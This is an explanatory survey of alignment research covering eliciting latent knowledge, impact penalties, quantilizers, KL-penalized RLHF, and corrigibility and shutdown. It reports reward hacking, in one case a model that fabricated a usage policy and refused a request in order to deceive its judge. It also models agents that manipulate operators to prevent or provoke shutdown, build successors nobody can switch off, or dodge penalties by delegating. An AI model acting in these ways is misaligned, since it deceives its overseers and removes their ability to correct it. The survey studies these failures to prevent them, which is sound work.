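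*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also uses a diamond as its example. An AI guards the diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out. The AI looks for plans whose predicted video people would like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. But to predict the video from a tampered camera, the predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a second part, the reporter, to tell people what the predictor knows.

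People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on these cases:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and answers what a person would conclude from them.

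When a plan fools the camera in a way no person would notice, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people made any mistakes in the training data, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

As with the tanks, two rules fit all the examples, but here querying a person doesn't help. A KWIK learner that considered both reporters would detect that they disagree and query a person. The person would give the same answer as the simulator, so the learner would discard the honest reporter.

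ARC linked the report to the 2014 problem when announcing it, saying that its core difficulty is "closely related to ontology identification". Christiano and colleagues claimed to have made the discussion of the problem more precise, not to have discovered it. Their method was a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. To keep the cases simple, they assumed that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets (diagrams of variables that depend on one another). They argued that a good strategy should work in this simple case too, whatever real networks are like.

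The report influenced other work. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem and applies it to the information that deep-learning models encode. *Implications of automated ontology identification* questions whether a general solution is possible. If a method could turn answers to easy questions into reliable answers to a few harder ones, people could add the new answers to the training data and repeat the process indefinitely. A limited set of easy answers would then settle far more questions than seems plausible. This suggests that the idea of such a method is flawed, but nobody has turned the argument into a proof.

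### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it is hard. In 2026 Anthropic still gave scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as examples of alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. It contrasted them with failures such as deception, for which researchers have public benchmarks. It cited Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks because flawed human judgment lets their errors pass. This is the problem of informed oversight applied to alignment research, and it is close to Soares and Fallenstein's reason for not delegating that research to machines.

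Much of the recent work on oversight is theoretical or still lacks a common measure of success. The British institute AISI published *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* in June 2025. In debate, AI systems argue about a claim so that a weaker judge can assess it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, a project listed by the research program MATS, is motivated by the concern that researchers have proposed many oversight methods without a systematic way to test them.

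In *Returning to ARC* (2026), announcing his return to lead the organization, Christiano wrote that present AI systems are not aligned with what people intend. He warned that if developers penalize bad behavior, models may keep seeking reward and just get better at escaping the penalty, and he thought the evidence of the last few years had made this look more likely. Taylor and colleagues used the sandwich to describe this failure, in which a system pursues the measurement instead of the thing measured. Christiano saw no interesting difference in kind between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government.

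He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In a comment, he explained that "break down" meant nobody could get competitive work out of such a system without it taking over. Another commenter objected that most existing methods amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and saw little sign of anything else in use.

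ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how a trained network produces its behavior and use them to predict how it will act in new situations. Christiano wrote that anyone can currently measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analyzing the network. An explanation of why a model is accurate in training might show that it gives true answers only when its inputs appear to come from training. This would serve the same purpose as ambiguity identification without requiring the right hypothesis in advance or a person who can label the disputed case. Longterm Wiki's copy of ARC's home page presents the work as part of the agenda in the 2021 report.

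The plan depends on two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thought very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, which gradient descent already does. He gave this less than even odds. He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and estimated that its work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are his guesses about his own project. He also thought there was a significant chance that, if the plan fails, ARC will know within six to twelve months.

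## Limiting how hard a system optimizes

However carefully people train a system, the goal it learns will probably differ in some cases from the one they meant. A system that searches through more plans is more likely to find those cases. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who explained that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables.

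Three problems in the 2016 agenda are about how to prevent this even if the goal is slightly wrong. Conservative concepts restrict what counts as reaching the goal. Impact measures restrict how much the system changes its surroundings along the way, and mild optimization restricts how hard it optimizes.

### Conservative concepts

Suppose people show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and ask it to make screwdrivers. It could train a classifier on the examples and build whatever the classifier gives the highest score as a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues worried that the system would make something like an extremely tiny screwdriver, which may be cheaper and easier to produce. In her talk, Taylor gave the example of a toxic sandwich, which technically counts as a sandwich.

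To see why the highest-scoring object tends to be strange, write the classifier's score for an object $x$ as

$$s(x) = t(x) + e(x)$$

where $t(x)$ is how good a screwdriver $x$ really is and $e(x)$ is the classifier's error. Training keeps the error small on objects like those in the examples. But the system searches through a huge number of designs that nobody has ever built, and a design with a large positive error has an advantage in that search. The negative examples don't help much, because they are things like spoons and hammers, not near-screwdrivers that a machine designed to get a high score.

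Image classifiers already have this weakness. MIRI's text of the talk describes a network that correctly labeled a picture as a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers made a tiny change to the picture, the network labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

One remedy is to add such cases to the training data with correct labels. But people may find very odd objects hard to label, and Taylor and colleagues noted that networks trained this way still have other adversarial examples. Another remedy is to use a generative adversarial network, but its distinguisher might reject a good screwdriver because its paint is a slightly different shade.

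The concept must not be too narrow either. If only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers count, the system can't make any new ones. Taylor and colleagues suggested counting only unambiguous cases, which connects the problem to ambiguity identification. If $H$ is the set of hypotheses that fit the training data, and $h(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a screwdriver under hypothesis $h$, the conservative concept is

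$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 1-\varepsilon \text{ for every } h \in H\}$$

This has the same weakness as KWIK learning. If no hypothesis in $H$ accounts for toxicity, they may all classify a screwdriver with a poisonous handle as fine. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that a natural concept of conservatism exists.

### Impact measures

A system can make an ordinary screwdriver and still wreck a factory to get the steel. Soares and Fallenstein discussed such side effects only briefly, under the name "domesticity", while Taylor and colleagues gave them their own section and discussed a specific proposal.

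Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had suggested comparing what happens if the system carries out a policy $\pi$ with what happens if it follows a null policy $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing. Let $V$ be a short list of important features of the world. The system then maximizes

$$U(\pi) - \lambda\, d\bigl(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \varnothing)\bigr)$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. One choice for $d$ is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other.

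Suppose an operator asks the system to build a house. The penalty gives the system a reason not to tear down the neighbors' houses for materials, but it also applies to the operator living in the new house, because that is a change too. If $V$ records only whether the house exists and whether the operator lives in it, and each change adds one point, then the penalty is two points for building the house and letting the operator in, and one point for building it and locking the operator out. If the goal is only that the house exists, the system locks the operator out. Similarly, a system that cured cancer would have a smaller measured impact if the patients died of something else soon afterwards.

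Taylor and colleagues proposed using a causal model to separate the two kinds of effect. Changes that result from achieving the goal, like the operator moving into the house, would not count, while destroying other houses would. They admitted that this distinction doesn't perfectly match what the operator finds acceptable. If the house later collapses because of a bad design, the collapse is a result of building it, although nobody wanted it. Spending money on bricks isn't a result of having the house, although the operator accepts it. They thought the system would have to ask about such cases.

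### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Later researchers measured impact by what the agent could still do afterwards. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. Let $R(s;x)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$. If $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is

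$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\bigl(0,\; R(s'_t;x)-R(s_t;x)\bigr)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. Breaking a vase is costly because the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. Moving the vase costs almost nothing, since the agent can put it back.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be chosen at random. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty for $a$ is proportional to

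$$\sum_i \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

The absolute value makes gains count as well as losses. An agent that seizes a large amount of money can then do much better at many goals, so it incurs a penalty for gaining power even if it breaks nothing.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to stop any irreversible change, including changes that people make. In one of Krakovna's test environments, sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person, and such an agent takes it off the belt so that nobody eats it. If the agent compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own work. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of the belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent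 had never acted.

A third baseline, the one in Turner's formula, compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. It also removes the reason to lock the operator out, because once the house is finished, doing nothing carries no penalty. But it doesn't encourage an agent to undo the effects of its earlier actions. If the agent has left a door open and the wind will soon blow over a vase, doing nothing also leaves the door open, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

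Armstrong found a problem with both measures. They track only what the agent itself can do, so the agent could avoid a penalty by building a second machine to pursue the goal. As long as the second machine keeps the agent's abilities the same as they would otherwise have been, for instance by restraining the agent, the measured impact stays low however much the world changes.

### Why satisficing isn't enough

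Any flaw in a penalty becomes more dangerous if the system tries very hard to reduce the penalty. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that, given an impact penalty, uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it. An instruction to make only 1,000 paperclips has a similar problem, because the system could keep checking its count, and then its sensors, to push the probability of success ever closer to 1.

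One way to limit optimization is to let the system stop once a plan is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and Bostrom suggested it for AI. A satisficer accepts any plan whose chance of success is above a threshold, such as 99.9%, so it can accept extreme plans too. If people ask for at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the plan "make as many as physically possible" very probably succeeds, and the system may find it first. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. A satisficer might also build a maximizer and leave the job to it, because that would be a very effective way to reach the threshold.

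Present systems often optimize mildly because they can't do any better, and programmers deliberately limit how far chess programs look ahead so that people can enjoy playing against them. Taylor and colleagues wanted a method that would keep optimization mild even when a system could easily do more. They found no accepted way to measure how hard a system is optimizing, which makes hard optimization difficult to penalize. As a first experiment, they suggested using games similar to old Atari games, with glitches that a clever player could exploit, and looking for methods that get high scores without using the glitches.

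### Quantilizers

Taylor had already proposed a more exact form of mild optimization, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, which might be how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share $q$ of the distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Order the actions so that $U(a_1) \le \dots \le U(a_n)$, and let $a_j$ be the action at which the total probability of the better ones, counted from the top, first reaches $q$. Then

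$$Q(a_i) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a_i)/q & \text{if } i > j \\ 1 - \sum_{l>j}\gamma(a_l)/q & \text{if } i = j \\ 0 & \text{if } i < j \end{cases}$$

With $q=1$ the agent simply imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it picks the best action that the base distribution ever takes.

The middle line gives the borderline action whatever probability is left over. This is never more than $\gamma(a_j)/q$, since the actions from $a_j$ upwards have a total base probability of at least $q$. So for every action,

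$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost that the utility function leaves out. The expected cost of using the quantilizer is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

which is at most $1/q$ times the expected cost of the base distribution. Nobody has to know what the cost is.

MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper uses the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million actions by human traders would cause a crash that costs \$1 billion. Imitating the traders then has an expected cost of \$1,000 per action. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ picks from the most profitable 1% of these actions. In the worst case, that 1% includes every action that causes a crash, so the chance of a crash rises to one in 10,000 and the expected cost to \$100,000 per action. A maximizer would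 cause a crash every time if that were the most profitable action.

No other method does better under the same limit. Suppose an agent takes some action with more than 100 times its base probability. If the whole hidden cost happens to fall on that action, the agent's expected cost is more than 100 times that of the base distribution. An agent that wants the guarantee therefore has to spread its choices over at least 1% of the distribution, and it does best by using the top 1%. (Picking the best of 100 random samples has the same bound on cost and is easier to do, but it gives up some expected utility for a given bound.)

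### What the base distribution has to do

The guarantee depends on how safe $\gamma$ is. If one in 100 of the traders' actions caused a crash, the bound would allow the quantilizer to cause one every time. Taylor and colleagues called this the main problem. People need a distribution from which a random action is safe but a random action in the top 1% is likely to complete the task.

For a hard task, these requirements conflict. If only one in a billion human plans would cure cancer, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding a cure, and the bound then allows a billion times the usual cost. In general, if a share $g$ of the base distribution succeeds and a share $b$ causes a disaster, the chance of a disaster with $q=g$ can be as high as $b/g$. A quantilizer is therefore safe for a task only if disastrous plans are much rarer than successful ones.

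The base distribution $\gamma$ also has to make it unlikely that the agent builds a maximizer. MIRI pointed out that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, since a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under $\gamma$. It might be bizarre under a distribution based on people in 2015, but this is less clear for one based on people who train powerful AI systems for a living.

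Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games because the factor of $1/q$ applies again at each decision. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and people make each one 1% of the time, so they cause the disaster once in a million tries. If each choice looks most profitable at its step, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ makes all three every time. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but requires a safe distribution over plans.

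The derivation also assumed that the utility function can only overlook costs. The post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition behind relying on demonstrations. A teacher may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. However, Carey showed that the guarantee disappears if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits. The hidden benefits of most ordinary actions could then offset terrible costs in the top 1%, making the average over the whole distribution look fine, so only plain imitation has a guarantee.

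Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was misleading. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but got rewards for being far to the right, a hopping robot got rewards for leaning forward, and a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Conventional reinforcement learners exploited all three rewards. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations got better true scores than those learners on every task. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better only on the hopping robot task, with $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. These results support quantilization as a way to avoid the worst exploits, but not as a reliable way to outperform the people it learns from.

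### Penalties for straying from a reference model

Developers commonly use a related method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is reward modeling applied to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which for a single prompt is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

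Here $y$ is a response, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is large if the trained model often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. The penalty is included because a model trained only to maximize reward may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The best possible policy under this objective is

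$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior, the reference model, on evidence from the reward. A quantilizer also reweights a base distribution, but it multiplies probabilities by $1/q$ at most. Here the factor depends on the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. If rewards have no upper limit, neither does the factor.

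The difference matters because KL divergence is an average. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a divergence of about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ from the reference model. If the reference model gives a terrible response once in a billion times, the quantilizer gives it at most once in ten million. Yet a policy that gives this response 20% of the time, and otherwise acts like the reference model, has a divergence of only 3.6. Limiting the divergence therefore protects less against rare disasters than limiting each action's probability.

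### When the penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a policy can exploit this. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper splits the reward into true utility and an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

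For example, suppose the reference model's chance of producing an error of at least $x$ is $1/x^2$. A policy that produces such responses with probability $10/x$ gains at least 10 in expected reward. Its divergence from the reference model is about 0.08 when $x$ is 1,000 and about 0.00015 when $x$ is a million. The policy can therefore get the extra reward with almost no penalty, even though its responses are on average no better than before. But if the chance of a large error is $e^{-x}$, the divergence stays near 10 however large $x$ is, so the penalty doesn't shrink towards zero.

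Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the penalty can raise true utility without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. They found the same split between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for an agent that picks at random among all actions above a reward threshold, one way to model a satisficer. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually gives no improvement over the original average. The same should happen to a quantilizer as $q$ shrinks, while its bound on hidden costs keeps getting worse.

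They examined two open-source reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed. They also searched for very high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and gained only about 0.02 in reward, so this failure doesn't seem to be common in the systems they studied. But they warned that real errors probably aren't independent of utility, so the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

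The reference model may be the weak point. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider an agent that stays close to a prediction of what trusted people would do. The predictor may give a small probability to an action those people would never take. A policy that sometimes takes that action can stay close to the predictor, yet its KL divergence from the people's actual behavior is infinite.

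They proved a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian predictor that uses Solomonoff's theory. For any hypothesis about how the trusted people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ that has never happened before, and then predicts that they will maximize the agent's reward. Its program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, which covers descriptions of the event and the reward, one number, and the code for the search. The predictor therefore gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original, and the two fit all evidence from before $E$ equally well. After $E$, the agent can follow a nearly reward-maximizing policy that diverges from the predictor by at most about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ were 20, a limit of 20 bits over the agent's lifetime would not prevent this.

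More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A quantilizer uses the same unreliable base distribution, but it can multiply the predictor's probabilities by at most $1/q$. If the predictor gave the reward-maximizing policy a one in a million chance, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ over whole policies would follow it at most once in 10,000 times.

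Because real language models aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, Cohen and colleagues also trained one with reinforcement learning, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The base model tended not to rule out simple behavior, and the trained agent exploited this, with results they called bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain, much like the learners in ambiguity identification. This predictor has good theoretical guarantees, but an exact version requires too much computation to be practical.

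A reference model can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports experiments with reference policies whose predictions varied less and less. The penalty became very large, which made training unstable or kept the agent from learning good behavior, even when the reference policy was right on average.

The penalty also makes the reference model's faults harder to remove. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response the reference model might produce, including harmful ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that near the end of training, making bad outputs less likely must lower the average return, with the penalty included. The method it proposes makes bad outputs rarer for a similar return, but doesn't remove the conflict.

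Some newer work finds little benefit from the KL penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models to imitate the judgments of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then used these judges to train other models, leaving out the penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models soon got higher scores from the judge and lower ones from gpt-oss-120b. When the judges reasoned first, the trained models also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but partly by deceiving it. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare its refusal appropriate. It won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark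 judged by GPT-4.1.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where small changes to the model make little difference to the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. A KL penalty also limits exploitation by keeping the model where the reward is likely to be right, but gradient regularization did better across several experiments, and in math tasks it stopped the trained model from fooling an AI judge. Unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't bound the harm that the reward leaves out.

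## Corrigibility in both agendas

Quantilizers and impact penalties can limit the damage a flawed goal does, but someone still has to find and fix the flaw. Developers can stop ordinary software and change it. A system smarter than its developers might be able to prevent this, and if it maximizes expected utility, it usually has an instrumental incentive to do so. Both MIRI agendas therefore include corrigibility, but they place it differently.

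### What changed between 2014 and 2016

Corrigibility is a separate problem in the 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein asked what sort of reasoning would reflect that an agent is incomplete and may be dangerously flawed. Nobody knew how to formalize such reasoning, so they worked on a toy version called the shutdown problem. The goal is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button but doesn't try to cause or prevent the press.

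Taylor and colleagues started from the incentives instead. They wanted to remove more than the incentive to resist shutdown, and they hoped to find a general method that would also work on incentives nobody had foreseen. For instance, a method for letting people switch an agent's objective might lead to an agent with no incentive to change how much computing power it has. That would make mild optimization easier, because designers could adjust the system's abilities to the task without worrying that it would acquire more.

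Both agendas aimed for a system that has no reason to resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein had rejected penalties for manipulation because an agent would look for kinds of manipulation that the definition missed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

Taylor and colleagues also kept the hope for a system that in some sense knows it is flawed and wants to shut down once it realizes people are trying to shut it down. A simple version would list the ways it might be flawed and do what is best on average across the list, but this fails if the list itself is flawed. They had no new solution to the shutdown problem and referred readers to existing work.

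### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues say a corrigible agent should accept correction, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and stay correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems. They chose shutdown as a small, precisely defined case of corrigibility, and did not expect anyone to attach their shutdown button to a real machine.

The programmers have a normal utility function $U_N$, which is their first attempt to write down what they want and may be wrong. They also have a shutdown function $U_S$, which rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one function $U$ that meets five requirements:

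1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. It builds successors and helper systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious combination is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. To see what goes wrong, suppose $U_N$ counts the sandwiches a robot makes, and shutting down after a press is worth $c$. The robot has three possible first actions:

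| First action | Sandwiches if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the work | 10 | 50% | $5 + 0.5c$ |
| Talk the programmers out of pressing | 9 | 10% | $8.1 + 0.1c$ |
| Alarm the programmers | 9 | 90% | $0.9 + 0.9c$ |

If $c$ is 1, the robot talks the programmers out of pressing the button, which raises its expected utility from 5.5 to 8.2. If $c$ is 20, it alarms them into pressing it, which raises its expected utility from 15 to 18.9. It works without manipulating them only if $c$ is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation lost the robot a hundredth of a sandwich instead of a whole one, this range would shrink to about 9.98 to 10.00.

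The incentive to alarm people could be very dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make somebody else press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson nevertheless defend giving AI the goal of being shut down, and argue that their proposal can overcome the worry about manipulation.

Even a well-chosen $c$ doesn't work for long. If the robot wins a lottery and can now make 100 sandwiches, it prefers making them to a shutdown worth 10, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button.

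### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and one of the paper's four authors, had suggested a correction that adjusts itself. *Utility indifference*, a page on LessWrong, credits him with the first proposal for the shutdown problem, although it considers the proposal unsuccessful. Soares and colleagues analyzed a variation:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

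$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's first action. The correction term $f(a)$ subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutdown and adds the utility it would expect if the button were not pressed.

Suppose shutting down is worth 1 under $U_S$. If the robot does its work, $f$ is 10 – 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. If it tries to influence the programmers in either direction, $f$ is 8 and the total is 9 whether or not somebody presses the button, so it does its work instead. After the lottery win, $f$ rises to 99, and a press is still worth the same as no press.

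If somebody presses the button, the robot has already taken its first action and can no longer change $f$, so it can only choose the next action that maximizes $U_S$, which is to shut down. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds in general, and that an agent with this utility function won't give up any $U_N$ just to change the chance of a press.

### Careless successors and managed news

The correction term has a serious side effect. Suppose the robot is writing software for a kitchen machine. The robot can spend a little time making the machine obey the shutdown button and end up with 9.99 sandwiches, or skip this step and make 10. Let $U_S$ be 1 if everything stops after a press and –1,000 if the machine keeps running.

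| Kitchen machine | Value if nobody presses | $U_S$ after a press | $f$ | Value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | –1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The term $f$ fully compensates the robot for the disaster, so the robot never gives up even a hundredth of a sandwich to avoid one. It therefore builds the machine that nobody can switch off, which violates the fourth requirement.

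The agent also acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, because it assigns a press the same value it expects without one. In an example from *Corrigibility*, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of $U_N$ given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm.

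This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that reasons this way could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown after every outcome except the best. If it can't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people press the button. If people tend to shut it down after what it considers good news, it has an incentive to change those people.

Soares and colleagues thought the problem with the coin might be fixable. The agent's reasoning resembles evidential decision theory. If it instead asked what would have happened had nobody pressed the button, the coin would still have an even chance of landing heads, and using the arm would be worth no more than watching. They left the details to later work, which would need the missing theory of counterfactuals.

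The kitchen machine is a harder case because its requirements conflict. An agent that maximizes $U_N$ until somebody presses the button must prefer 10 sandwiches to 9.99. To keep its successors correctable, it has to give up some $U_N$, and nobody had said how much. It shouldn't give up an unlimited amount, since it could then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Armstrong's version avoids the failure with successors, but it makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

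Taylor and colleagues' requirements for a switchable objective follow from these failures. The agent should have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, should want to preserve its ability to switch, and should have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. They knew of no method that met all three requirements.

The shutdown function is also difficult to write. An agent putting up a building could endanger people by stopping its cranes at once, but dismantling the building would keep part of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require giving up utility maximization altogether, although they didn't know what would replace it.

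### Safely interruptible agents

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind took a different approach, starting with learning algorithms. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes utility indifference and interruptibility as attempts to formalize two separate pieces of corrigibility. Utility indifference concerns changes to an agent's final goals, and interruptibility concerns temporary changes to its behavior.

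*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it back in. A trip outside brings a reward of only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The operators wanted it to fetch boxes and never meant their interruptions to be part of the task.

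Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a change in the agent's behavior instead of a change in its surroundings. In a given situation, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a) + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi(a)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy the interruption forces on it, and $I$ is 1 if the operator has signaled an interruption and 0 if not. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the signal takes effect at step $t$. It has to start below 1, because a robot that people stopped on every trip would never learn what fetching boxes is worth. The agent is safely interruptible if $\theta_t$ can rise toward 1 while the agent still learns to do what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

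Whether an algorithm qualifies depends on how it learns from the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward follows from action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, with reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, they move the estimate toward

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{actual}})$$

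where $\gamma$ is the weight given to later reward. Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, and interruptions make it stand still half the time. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, Q-learning values going outside at about 1, because it counts the best available next action even if something else happens. Sarsa counts what actually happens, arrives at about 0.5, and prefers to sort boxes for 0.6.

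To be safely interruptible, Sarsa needs only a small change: after an interruption, it has to update on an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every algorithm can be changed as easily, and called methods that search directly for a good policy an unclear case. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, lists policy-gradient methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes helps. This matters today because developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods.

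| Algorithm | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes, under the usual conditions for it to learn the best policy |
| Sarsa | Only after a small change |
| Policy gradient | Not as it stands |
| AIXI | A poor candidate, because it doesn't explore enough |
| An ideal learner for all deterministic computable worlds | Yes, after small changes, but no computer can run it |

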